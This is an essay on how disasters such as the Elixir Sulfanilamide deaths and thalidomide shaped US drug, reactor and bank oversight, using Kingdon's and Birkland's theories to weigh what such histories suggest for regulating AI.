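# How Thalidomide, Nuclear Controversy and Banking Panics Shaped Drug, Reactor and Bank Oversight, and What That Suggests for AI

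## Three kinds of oversight and the claim that disasters shaped them

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new medicine, run a nuclear reactor or take insured deposits has to answer to a federal agency. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug may go on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a utility may build and operate a reactor. Three agencies divide the supervision of most banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the Treasury; the Federal Reserve, the central bank; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The usual account traces each arrangement to a founding event, meaning a disaster, near miss or controversy that supposedly created it. It attributes the 1962 drug law to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects; the 1974 law that split the Atomic Energy Commission to a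 public fight over reactor safety; and the Federal Reserve and deposit insurance to banking panics.

People now cite these stories as precedents for artificial intelligence. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), a preliminary essay by a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, traces talk of an "FDA for Algorithms" back to 2017 and quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asked Congress for an "FDA-like regulatory regime". *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) scored every federal agency with available data on traits such as risk assessment and enforcement against large firms, and the FDA, the NRC and all three bank regulators ranked in the top five per cent. The ranking is weak evidence that these agencies are good models for AI oversight, because part of the score comes from counting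 restrictive words in regulations, and the FDA rule with the highest score concerns food labels. The paper offers the ranking only as a list of cases worth studying.

### Approval, licensing and supervision at work

Approval means that a government body must permit a product before anyone sells it, based on evidence the maker supplies. Carpenter defines it more narrowly, as a process in which the regulator requires the firm to experiment on the product, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may market it. Many governments require a fee or a form before a business can open, and the FDA inspects food without vetting most new foods. Neither practice meets his definition, because neither bases a decision on required experiments.

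A new drug application combines the two. A company tests a promising molecule on animals, files its plans with the FDA, and then tests the molecule on people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phase II and III trials look for safety and efficacy in patients. The FDA sees the trials' progress at roughly the same time as the company, though less precisely. The company then submits a very large dossier containing the trial results, manufacturing data and a proposed label, and the agency approves or refuses the drug. After approval, the agency can still demand more trials, require a new warning or take the drug off the market. Carpenter observes that most of the cost lies in the experiments before the decision, and that the agency's power to set rules for them depends heavily on its veto. A company with other molecules in development has a further reason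 to comply, since most of its future profit depends on later decisions by the same officials.

Each reactor licence covers a particular facility. All but two of the commercial reactors now running in the country were licensed in two steps under Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations. The utility first submits a preliminary safety analysis that describes the site, the design and the accidents the plant should withstand. NRC staff review it, a standing committee of outside experts gives a separate opinion, and a licensing board holds a hearing at which neighbours and state governments can object. If the application succeeds, the agency issues a construction permit. Near the end of construction, the utility files a final safety analysis and applies for an operating licence, which limits how the operators may run the plant. NRC inspectors work at the site, and the agency can order a shutdown.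 Since 1989, utilities have been able to apply instead for a combined licence to build and run a plant.

Two identical reactors need separate licences because the NRC reviews the site and the operator as well as the reactor. Drug companies can test their products in clinical trials, but nobody can test reactor meltdowns that way. The safety case for a reactor therefore rests largely on engineering analysis of accidents that have never happened.

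Supervision is continuous, with no single gate of this sort. Officials check that a firm obeys written rules and also press it to correct its practices. Federal law calls for a full on-site bank examination every twelve months, or every eighteen for smaller banks in good condition. Examiners read loan files, question managers and assess whether the bank could meet heavy withdrawals. They score the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The directors receive a confidential report listing problems to fix. If they are slow to act, the agency can issue a formal order, restrict growth or dividends, or remove managers. Most of the pressure is much milder than these measures, and banks do not need an examiner's approval for individual loans.

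So a lot depends on what the examiner gets to see. In *The Banker's Thumb*, a draft history of American bank supervision, Conti-Brown and Vanatta describe how Michigan in 1837 let almost anyone open a bank but sent state examiners to count the coin behind each bank's paper notes. One winter the examiners kept finding fresh, heavy sled tracks ahead of them on the road. The bankers were hauling one load of silver from vault to vault just ahead of the inspection, so every bank looked sound although none was.

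"An FDA for AI" could refer to any part of this, and Carpenter complains that the debate has relied on vague metaphors. Four features define the form of an oversight regime: what officials review, when they review it, who decides, and what the decider can stop or order.

| | Drug approval | Reactor licensing | Bank supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials review | One product, through experiments the maker has to run | One plant: its design, site and operator | A whole firm: its condition and its management |
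| When | Before sale, with follow-up afterwards | Before construction and before operation, then throughout the plant's life | At regular intervals for as long as the bank exists |
| Who decides | The FDA | The NRC, after staff review, outside advice and a hearing | The Comptroller, the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, depending on the bank's charter and membership |
| What the decider can stop or order | Refuse sale, require trials or warnings, withdraw the drug | Refuse a permit or licence, order changes, shut the plant | Demand corrections, restrict business, remove managers |

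The features can vary separately. Suppose one regulator has sixty days to object to a product, after which the maker may sell it, and another must consent before any sale. Both review the same product at the same stage, but if an overworked official does nothing, the product goes on sale under the first regulator and stays off the market under the second. Real agencies also combine the three kinds of oversight. The FDA inspects drug factories, the NRC monitors its licensees day to day much as a supervisor would, and a new bank needs a charter before it opens. The three labels describe where an agency has most of its leverage.

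### The claim in two versions

The strong version of the claim is that a disaster determines the form of oversight. A poisoning leads to an agency built to catch poisons, a panic leads to one built to stop panics, and a different disaster would have led to a different regulator. The weak version is that somebody had already written the proposal, with its main features more or less set, and the disaster determined only when it became law.

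Which version is right matters for forecasting AI oversight. If the strong version is right, the form of an AI regulator depends on the particular accident that prompts it, which may not have happened yet, so today's bills are a poor guide. If the weak version is right, those bills are probably the best guide available, and an accident would mainly provide the votes to pass them. Finding that a regulator's important powers were already in force when its supposed founding event took place would count against both versions.

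### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have worked on a general form of this problem since John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which he based on interviews with people who made American health and transport policy. Kingdon saw problems, proposals and politics as three streams running more or less independently through government. Politics here includes the national mood, interest groups and who holds office. A policy window is the short period in which a known problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Problems usually need a push to get noticed, and Kingdon called one kind of push a focusing event. He used the term loosely to cover disasters, symbols that suddenly catch on and even a policymaker's personal experience.

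Birkland's *After Disaster*, a 1997 study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, limited focusing events to disasters. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) restates his definition. A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, it harms a definable place or community or reveals the possibility of such harm, and the public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time. A near miss can therefore qualify. A pandemic that builds over months fits the definition badly, as does a controversy that lasts for years, so some founding events are not focusing events in Birkland's sense.

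He also speaks of *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will move an agenda. Histories of regulation can easily lose that caution, because they call an event "founding" only after a law has followed it and leave out the disasters that led to nothing. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event tends not to open a policy window, and that experience accumulated over several more often does, so it is worth looking for earlier disasters where tradition credits only one.

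When a policy window opens, the policies adopted are mostly ones that had already been prepared. The advocates Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", a phrase that appears in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that these advocates need solutions ready because attention often shifts to another problem before officials can work out a solution from scratch, and most windows close unused.

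This mostly supports the weak version, but an event's timing can also affect the form oversight takes. The stock of ready proposals changes from year to year, so an event that makes reform possible early may lock in a cruder draft than a later one would have. When several rival drafts are ready, the event may also favour the one that seems to address it, even if the event did not inspire that draft.

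Birkland has moved in this direction himself. His earlier work treated a disaster as something that brings causes into focus and so narrows the debate about remedies. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference draft, calls that account incomplete at best. He now argues that large events become symbols, and that each group reads its own cause into them. His main example is the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks, and many if not most of its provisions had been on the wish lists of the political right for years. Lawmakers acted before an inquiry had established what went wrong. The commission of inquiry came more than a year after the attacks and reported in 2004, when the Department of Homeland Security was already open. Even on aviation security, Birkland found that the attacks revived a wide range of older proposals,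 most of them familiar to specialists, rather than focusing debate only on cockpit doors and passenger screening. In his view, events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but they do not make new policies by themselves.

### What founding moments leave out

Both versions of the claim assume that a regime gets its form when its law is passed. Conti-Brown and Vanatta warn against this assumption, which they call the "Big Bang" theory of institutions, in which scholars study what the founders intended and suppose that the institution developed in a straight line from there. They write that knowing how Congress put together the National Bank Acts of the 1860s tells us very little about how supervision worked in practice or how it changed.

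Conti-Brown and Vanatta's most telling evidence is the Examiner's Report, the form on which the Comptroller's examiners wrote up each bank. It stayed much the same from 1866 until 1953, through the Panic of 1907, the creation of the Federal Reserve in 1913, the Great Depression and the creation of the FDIC in 1933. If crises set the form of supervision, the list of things an examiner had to report should have changed more than it did. But this is only one agency's form, and it would not record even a change as large as deposit insurance. The evidence does suggest layering, which means adding new bodies or powers to the old ones without replacing them. The country had one federal bank regulator in 1864, and Conti-Brown and Vanatta count eight today, though the exact number depends on what is included.

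Conti-Brown and Vanatta tie the Comptroller's office to the Civil War, the Federal Reserve to the Panic of 1907 and the FDIC to the Depression, and they borrow from evolutionary biology the idea of long quiet periods broken by short bursts of change. But they object to inferring an agency's present practice from its founding. Social scientists call the underlying mechanism path dependence. Early choices make some later choices easier than others because staff, skills and routines build up around whatever came first. Bank examination began as a visit to the bank's offices, and Conti-Brown and Vanatta find that it remained one even as American banks opened branches abroad that examiners struggled to reach.

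### Four questions for each case

Four questions help to separate what an event caused from what it merely accompanied.

1. What was already drafted or in place? The evidence is in earlier bills, agency practice, state law and the habits of the industry. The more of the four features that turn up here, the worse for the strong version.

2. What did the event change about timing? Nobody can observe the year in which a law would have passed without the disaster. The nearest substitute is the condition of the bill just beforehand. One that had sat in committee for years and then passed in weeks probably owes its date to the event, whereas one that had already cleared a chamber may owe it very little.

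3. Which provisions answer the event's own causes? A clause that would have prevented the disaster, and that no earlier draft contains, is the best evidence the strong version can hope for. Provisions that have nothing to do with what went wrong point to advocates who had been waiting, as with the Patriot Act.

4. What was settled only afterwards? Statutes leave a great deal to regulations, court rulings and the working habits of staff. The headings on which examiners now score a bank come from an agreement among the regulators in 1979, with the last of the six added in the 1990s. They appear in none of the founding statutes of 1864, 1913 and 1933.

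## The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths and the 1938 drug law

In 1937 an American company could sell a new medicine without testing it or telling the government. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt only with impure ingredients and false labels. The FDA, then part of the Department of Agriculture, looked for violations after products reached the shops, then went to court to have the goods seized or the maker punished. A 1912 amendment covered false claims of a cure only if they were also fraudulent, and the maker of Banbar, a horsetail-weed extract sold as a diabetes remedy, was acquitted under it.

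Sulfanilamide worked against streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely in tablets and powder. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported in June 1937 that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. Harold Watkins, the company's chief chemist, found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and Massengill sent out 633 shipments under the name Elixir Sulfanilamide. Diethylene glycol causes kidney failure, and the victims, many of them children with sore throats, were ill for one to three weeks. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent was toxic, and a few simple animal tests would have confirmed it.

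The first shipments left in early September. On 11 October the American Medical Association (AMA) heard from doctors in Tulsa that patients were dying, and its laboratory identified the solvent. The FDA learned of the deaths three days later and put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work tracking down the drug. Massengill had already sent telegrams asking for the product back, but they gave no hint that it could kill, so the FDA made the company send blunter ones. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons made.

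The death toll is usually given as 105. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* breaks this down into 71 adults and 34 children, and the medical history *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) gives the same total. Accounts from the time gave lower figures, from 73 to a little over 90, and a few later ones give 107.

The FDA had very little legal basis for acting, because selling a poisonous medicine was not an offence. But an "elixir" was by definition a solution in alcohol, and Massengill's contained none, so the label was false. The government made 25 seizures on that ground, which Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, called "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding". If Massengill had called the product a "solution", Ballentine notes, the agency could not have brought any charge.

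### A bill in its fifth year

By then a replacement for the 1906 law had been before Congress for more than four years. Rexford Tugwell, an Assistant Secretary of Agriculture in the new Roosevelt administration, started work on it in the spring of 1933. Most of the ideas came from FDA officials, and a few outside lawyers helped write the draft. One of those lawyers, Cavers, gives a detailed account of the bill's passage in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, though he admits to being a biased judge. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the draft on 12 June 1933 without having read all of it.

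The early bills covered cosmetics and advertising and gave food standards the force of law, but they did not require drugs to be checked before sale. Cavers's group had been told to work within the existing administrative framework, so the FDA would still have acted only after a drug was on the market. Cavers thought a licensing system would protect consumers much better, if it were feasible. But he also thought Congress would not have accepted one, and he doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific problems involved.

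Even this more modest bill ran into trouble. Nearly every member of the House had an affected business in the district, and newspapers and magazines depended on the advertising that the bill would have policed. Cavers found that the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Roosevelt supported the bill but never made it a priority. Few opponents expected to stop reform altogether, because defeating the bill might have lost them their customers' trust and would have invited another campaign. They wanted a law narrow enough for them to accept. Cavers writes that there was seldom reason to doubt that Congress would pass something.

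Most of the delay came from three disputes. In one, makers of patent medicines wanted to limit the FDA's power to seize a product in many places at once, because such seizures forced them to defend themselves in many courts. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 for an amendment that would have allowed the agency only one seizure of a misbranded drug while the case was pending, unless it first showed that the drug was imminently dangerous.

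The dispute over advertising did more damage to the bill. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, already had jurisdiction over advertisements and lobbied hard to keep the FDA out. By June 1936 both chambers had passed versions of the bill but were deadlocked on this point. The House rejected a compromise by 190 to 70, and the bill died. Apple growers, meanwhile, worried about official limits on the lead and arsenic their sprays left on fruit, and wanted judges to be free to overrule the department on questions of scientific fact.

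Copeland tried again, and the Senate passed a new version in March 1937. It was still in a House committee when Massengill began shipping the elixir.

### The clause the deaths added

Cavers concedes that the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had enacted one of these bills. The FDA would have had a proper ground for seizing the drug, because it was dangerous when taken as directed, but could have acted only after somebody noticed the deaths.

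That autumn Copeland introduced a short separate bill to bar from interstate commerce any drug "not generally recognized as safe for use" unless the seller held a notice from the Secretary of Agriculture finding that the drug was not unsafe. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky proposed a fuller version, which the House committee folded into the main bill. The Senate passed Copeland's version without debate on 5 May 1938, although industry had spent five years attacking almost every section of the larger bill.

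The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938, worked differently from Copeland's text. The maker of a new drug had to file an application with evidence that the drug was safe. As FDA historian John Swann explains in *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the application took effect automatically if officials had not acted within 60 days, and the company could then start selling. To prevent that, an official had to object in time, for example by returning the application as incomplete.

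The 1938 Act set up a notification system, in which a company told the government what it meant to sell and could go ahead unless the government objected. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, overstates this as "pre-market approval of all new drugs". The maker had to produce the evidence, but the agency had to act to keep a drug off the market. Copeland's text would have put both burdens on the maker, because nobody could have sold a drug without a favourable finding. That requirement dropped out at some point between his bill and the final Act.

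The difference mattered because FDA received so many applications. FDA's *Part III*, the next chapter of the same history, reports more than 6,000 in the first nine years, or about thirteen a week, each with its own deadline. Still, the 1938 rule was a big improvement on what came before. A company that had to file safety evidence had a reason to collect some, and Massengill had collected none. Because the agency could say no within 60 days, it could also bargain with companies over what evidence to collect.

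The clause also exempted drugs already on the market, and *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation* notes that the FDA could remove one of these only by proving in court that it was dangerous. Makers of new drugs did not have to show that their products worked, although officials considered effectiveness when they judged safety.

### How much the deaths explain

The 1938 Act has become the standard example of what Carpenter, the political scientist whose definition of approval appears above, and Gisela Sin call the "tragedy narrative". In this theory of regulation, a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unregulated market, the public is outraged, and elected officials respond with rules. Its main rival, capture theory, holds that regulation tends to serve the industry it regulates. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Sin point out that the supposed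 triggers have little in common. They include journalism, such as Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, which eased the way for the 1906 food and drug law; sudden disasters, such as the gas leak at Bhopal; and epidemics that emerge slowly, such as the thalidomide birth defects. Carpenter and Sin re-examine the 1938 case using the records of the FDA, the congressional committees and the AMA, as well as Copeland's own papers.

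The archives matter because outrage over the deaths can explain why legislators wanted to act, but not how the rules were chosen. Many of the choices behind the 1938 law were made before anyone died. The FDA was already the enforcing agency. The provisions on cosmetics, food standards and false labelling date from the 1933 draft. Copeland began making concessions to industry the next year, when he dropped a plan to let the government set several quality grades for each food. The FDA had also set a small precedent for checking substances before use by certifying batches of coal-tar food colouring as harmless, a service it had developed without authority from Congress. But none of the bills that Cavers traces from 1933 to the summer of 1937 required drug makers to show the government evidence of safety before selling a drug.

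The effect of the deaths on the law's timing is harder to judge. FDA's official history says that the outcry propelled the bill through Congress, and Ballentine says more cautiously that it hastened enactment. There is some support for both accounts, since the Act became law about eight months after the first reports from Tulsa. But the House did not act on the main bill during a special session that autumn, when the deaths were fresh in the news. The advertising dispute, which had killed the bill in 1936, was settled through a separate bill to strengthen the Federal Trade Commission. The Senate had passed that bill in March 1937, before Massengill had made any elixir, and the House then used it to give the commission control over food and drug advertising. Copeland conceded the point in March 1938.

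The apple growers did not give way. In the spring of 1938 they persuaded the House committee to let any of the country's more than 80 federal district courts block a food or drug regulation. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, replied that his department would rather keep the old law than accept the new one on those terms. Half a year after the poisonings, the government was prepared to lose the whole bill, including the new-drug clause, over a provision that mattered most to fruit growers. House and Senate negotiators softened the provision in June. So Congress might well have passed some version of the main bill in 1938 or soon after without the elixir deaths, which probably brought the date forward by less than the legend implies.

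The new clause matches the cause of the deaths much more closely. Massengill sold an untested mixture, and the law now required evidence that new drugs were safe. A test on a few animals, which any application would have needed, would have revealed the poison. Congress also treated this part as urgent. Cavers notes that the sections on new and dangerous drugs took effect when the Act was signed, while most of the Act took effect a year later. Of the four features of an oversight regime, the deaths changed what officials reviewed and when, and they gave the FDA the power to block a drug before it was sold. The episode is the strongest evidence for the tragedy narrative in the history of American drug law.

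Not every drug disaster had the same effect. When Campbell called for a stronger law in 1937, he reminded the public of dinitrophenol, another new drug that manufacturers had sold recklessly a few years earlier. It had killed and blinded people and was still doing so. The cause was much the same, yet no new-drug clause followed. One likely reason is that dinitrophenol did its damage over years, while the elixir killed about a hundred people in a few weeks and inspectors could trace it bottle by bottle. Birkland's definition of a focusing event fits the elixir far better. The agency was also ready to use the disaster to gain support for a stronger law. According to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later history of the FDA, Carpenter documents how its officials exploited openings to widen their influence. Campbell's statement is a fair example.

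The deaths also did not settle whether a new drug needed government approval before it could be sold. Copeland's bill and the final Act responded to the same poisoning within a few months of each other, but took opposite positions on approval. That is a problem for the strong version of the claim, even in its best case.

Some of the most lasting parts of the system came later. Within two months of the Act's passage, the FDA began to identify drugs, including the sulfas, that no label could make safe for patients to use on their own and that would therefore need a doctor's prescription. Some drugstores had sold the elixir without one. Arguments over which drugs should need a prescription lasted until Congress settled the question in 1951. Animal testing may be a more direct legacy. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a 2026 critique of the practice, treats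 1938 as the moment that locked it into drug development and argues that Congress added the requirement in haste. That criticism is only partly fair, because months passed between Copeland's bill and the final vote. But animal testing was an obvious choice, since it would have caught the poison in the elixir. The 60-day rule lasted until 1962, when Congress replaced it with a requirement that the FDA actually approve each new drug.

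## Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

The 1962 drug amendments, commonly known as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, ended the 60-day rule and required companies, for the first time, to prove that their new drugs worked. President Kennedy signed them on 10 October 1962. They were named after Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee and Representative Oren Harris of Arkansas. Kefauver had begun investigating the drug industry's prices in 1959, two years before anyone linked the German sedative thalidomide to birth defects, although most accounts credit the law to thalidomide.

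### Kefauver's inquiry into drug prices

Kefauver had made his name with televised hearings on organised crime, run for vice-president in 1956 and then investigated the steel and car industries. Late in 1959 his Senate subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly began investigating large drug companies, which he suspected of fixing prices, especially on antibiotics. The main broad-spectrum antibiotics had all cost exactly the same for a decade (Higby, 2017), but company executives insisted that this did not prove collusion. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) gives the common price as $5.10 for sixteen tablets. Upjohn charged 14 cents for a tablet of Orinase, a diabetes drug, that cost about a cent to make. Its president testified that the company had set the price by looking at insulin, the drug's competitor.

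Kefauver blamed high drug prices on patents and the way doctors chose drugs. American law let a company patent the molecule itself, so it could alter a drug slightly and get a new patent. Many other countries allowed patents only on the process for making a drug. Patients paid for drugs that their doctors chose. Companies spent about $750 million on advertising in 1959, and by then 44 states, up from four in 1953, required pharmacists to dispense the exact brand on the prescription. The industry replied that its profits funded research and compensated for the risk that a drug would fail.

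The subcommittee took up effectiveness as part of this argument about prices. Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) quotes a former drug-company medical director who told the subcommittee that companies "market so many of their failures". He said that by the time doctors learned a heavily promoted new drug was no use, the company had two more to replace it. Kefauver concluded that it would be cheaper for the government to check the claims before sale than for doctors and patients to find out afterwards.

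After 17 months of hearings and more than 10,000 pages of testimony, Senator Estes Kefauver introduced Senate bill 1552 in 1961. It would have given a company three years of exclusive rights to a new drug, after which it had to license the drug to competitors for a fixed fee of 8 per cent. A modified drug, or a new combination of old ones, would have earned a patent only if it worked better than existing drugs. The bill would also have let the FDA judge whether drugs worked, put controls on prescription advertising and called for simple generic names.

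The whole pharmacy trade, from manufacturers to drugstores, opposed the bill. The industry bought advertisements in *Reader's Digest* and *Look* that contrasted American drug research with Russia's, and its allies in the Senate treated the bill as an attack on free enterprise. The American Medical Association, which relied heavily on drug advertising in its journal, objected to the effectiveness clause in particular, arguing that only extensive use by large numbers of doctors could show whether a drug worked. The *New England Journal of Medicine* supported most of the bill in three editorials, though not the patent clauses. The last editorial appeared on 16 November 1961, a day after the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz told thalidomide's maker that he suspected the drug of causing birth defects. Doctors had therefore already debated whether to require proof of effectiveness when almost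 nobody in America had heard of thalidomide.

The bill never gathered enough support for a vote on the Senate floor. Kefauver refused to drop any part of it, and Wilkening writes that this lost him the backing of Kennedy, who had won narrowly in 1960 and did not want to use political capital on it. Kennedy did want an effectiveness clause, and in March 1962 he asked Congress for one, along with factory standards and simpler drug names. The licensing clause was dropped in committee. In June, administration officials and staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee privately agreed on a weaker version of what remained. Nobody told Kefauver, who denounced the deal on the Senate floor.

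### Frances Kelsey and the 60-day clock

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. A month later her supervisors gave her an application from the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati, which wanted to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. In an FDA oral history, she recalled that she was the newest reviewer and that her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. The drug was already very popular abroad. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* puts West German consumption in 1960 at a million doses a day.

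Kelsey, the chemist Lee Geismar and the pharmacologist Jiro Oyama each found problems with the application. Kelsey thought the claims went well beyond the evidence, since many of the thirty or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. Geismar, who had trained in Germany, found mistakes in Merrell's translations. Oyama pointed out that animals absorbed thalidomide poorly, so its apparent harmlessness in animals was weak evidence that it was safe for people.

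Any one of these gaps was enough for the agency to send a letter calling the application incomplete. Merrell then had to resubmit it, which gave the agency another 60 days. On the fifty-ninth day, somebody would prod the reviewers to make sure a letter had gone out. Kelsey understood that the agency had once missed the deadline for another drug, which then went on sale by default.

Early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling in their limbs after taking thalidomide for some time. That seemed a strange effect for a simple sleeping pill. Joseph Murray, Merrell's contact with the agency, had seen the same letter but had not mentioned it in several phone calls. Kelsey asked the company for more evidence of safety, and in May she sent it a letter, which Murray thought slightly libellous, saying it had not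 been forthright about the nerve damage.

The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. FDA doctors had recently learned that newborns could not break down some drugs as adults can, and that hormones given to prevent miscarriage had masculinised some baby girls. She reasoned that if thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves in a few months, it might well harm a fetus exposed for up to nine. Merrell had studied only the drug's use late in pregnancy, and it offered to put a warning on the label. In September 1961 the company brought in its own investigators to argue for approval. They stopped criticising the FDA when somebody asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data. Kelsey had not predicted missing limbs, and she admitted being "very surprised" when Murray phoned on 30 November to tell her that the German maker was withdrawing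 the drug. Merrell withdrew its application on 8 March 1962.

Warsh (2018), a historian who follows Carpenter on this point, argues that Kelsey belonged to a team of reviewers applying new professional standards, and was not the woman alone against a powerful corporation that the popular story presents. The three separate sets of objections support this view, although Kelsey remembered that the reviewers worked in different offices and were "not much of a team".

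The FDA therefore stopped thalidomide under the 1938 Act, which already let it refuse a drug for lack of evidence of safety. This weakens any account in which the near miss exposed an agency unable to block a dangerous drug. But thalidomide came close to approval. Kelsey suspected that Merrell's application was so poor because the company took approval for granted after the drug's success in Europe. A careful application in September 1960 would have reached her months before the letter about nerve damage, and she might have had little reason to refuse it. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who investigated the German cases early in 1962, argued that the drug could have passed under American law as it stood.

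### The American exposure

Although the FDA kept Kevadon out of pharmacies, thousands of Americans took it. Before 1962 a company could send an unapproved drug to any qualified investigator if the label marked it as experimental, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases. Merrell used this exemption to promote the drug. Its salesmen told doctors that approval was close, and many doctors understood that they need not bother much with records. Merrell's application named only 30 or 40 investigators, but Time's *Medicine* column reported in August 1962 that the company had supplied 1,231 doctors.

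In December 1961, after the news from Germany, Merrell wrote to the doctors named in its application. The Scientific American podcast episode *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* puts their number at 37. The company did not contact the other doctors who had the drug until the following spring. The FDA assumed that the first letters had gone to all of them. It asked for a complete list in April 1962, then sent inspectors to the doctors one by one.

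Most accounts put the American toll at about 20,000 patients and 17 deformed infants, but both figures need some care. Tantibanchachai, in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, reports that Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets and that about 20,000 patients took the drug. She writes that at least 207 of them were pregnant and that 17 of those later reported deformed infants. Kelsey, however, writes that the agency questioned doctors, checked birth statistics and tied only ten births to trial samples. It tied seven or more to tablets that the mothers had obtained overseas. Seventeen is therefore the agency's count for the whole country, and Merrell's samples account for a little over half of it.

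The agency probably missed some cases. Kelsey said that she did not claim to have found them all, since doctors had handed the tablets out casually, some parents avoided publicity and nobody could count the miscarriages and stillbirths. The 20,000 is also an estimate. The New York Times' *Thalidomide Use Did Happen Here, These Americans Say* (2020) gives it as an upper figure for trials by two companies, one of which, Smith, Kline & French, had tested the drug as early as 1956. The American survivors' group behind *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US* disputes the official account and says that five million doses entered the country. Even by the group's figures, the United States had far less of the drug than West Germany. Worldwide, thalidomide injured more than 10,000 babies.

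### The summer of 1962

American newspapers and magazines had published the main facts by the spring of 1962, but the public hardly noticed. *Time* reported the birth defects in February, under the headline "Sleeping Pill Nightmare", and gave the drug's American brand name. On 12 April the *New York Times* covered Taussig's findings on page 37. She also testified before a House committee that was already considering changes to the drug laws.

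Warsh told Scientific American that Kefauver's staff leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, whose editors gave it to Morton Mintz, a general reporter, because they thought their science writer was dull. Mintz's front-page article on 15 July presented Kelsey as a heroine, and papers across the country picked up the story. As the public learned how many doctors had received samples, what had seemed a lucky escape became a scandal. On 1 August Kennedy opened a press conference by calling for more protection against "harmful or worthless drug products". A week later he gave Kelsey the highest federal award for a career civil servant.

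Thalidomide only loosely fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It injured babies over several years, mostly in other countries, and American officials knew about the danger months before the American public did. Reports in February and April drew little attention, though they described much the same harm as the July article that caused an outcry. The July article had a heroine, and Kefauver had a bill waiting to be revived, which is largely consistent with Kingdon's account of policy windows.

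The administration now asked Congress for a stronger text than the one its officials had accepted in June. FDA staff drafted new provisions on drug trials. The final law carries the number of Kefauver's 1961 bill, S. 1552, although FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* gives the impression that he introduced his legislation afresh. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously in early October. Kelsey recalled that a fight of five or six years "suddenly melted away".

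Peltzman doubts that Congress would have regulated effectiveness without thalidomide. That may be too strong, since the president had requested an effectiveness clause in March and a House committee was already at work. The scandal clearly affected when the law passed. Without it, Congress might well have passed some drug law in 1962 or 1963, but probably a weaker one, closer to the June deal.

### What the law did, and what Kefauver lost

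Congress assigned the powers in the Drug Amendments of 1962 to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department then included the FDA.

- Effectiveness: officials had to refuse a drug if they found "a lack of substantial evidence" that it would do what its label claimed. The Act defined such evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations" by qualified experts. A drug had to live up to its own label, but it did not have to be better than existing drugs.
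- Approval: nobody could sell a new drug until the agency had approved it. Officials had 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, and a missed deadline no longer put the drug on the market. The Secretary could also suspend an approval immediately if the drug posed an imminent hazard.
- Human trials: the Secretary could require animal results before any test on people, signed undertakings from the doctors running the trial, and records of what happened. The doctors had to tell patients that the drug was experimental and obtain their consent, except where they thought this "not feasible" or against the patient's interests.
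- Manufacturing: a drug counted as adulterated if its maker did not follow "current good manufacturing practice". Every producer had to register each year, and inspectors had to visit at least once every two years.
- Advertising: prescription drug advertisements had to summarise side effects and effectiveness, and to print the generic name at least half as large as the brand name. Responsibility for them moved from the Federal Trade Commission to the FDA.
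- Names and later reports: the Secretary could choose a single official name for each drug, and companies had to report what they learned about a drug after approval.

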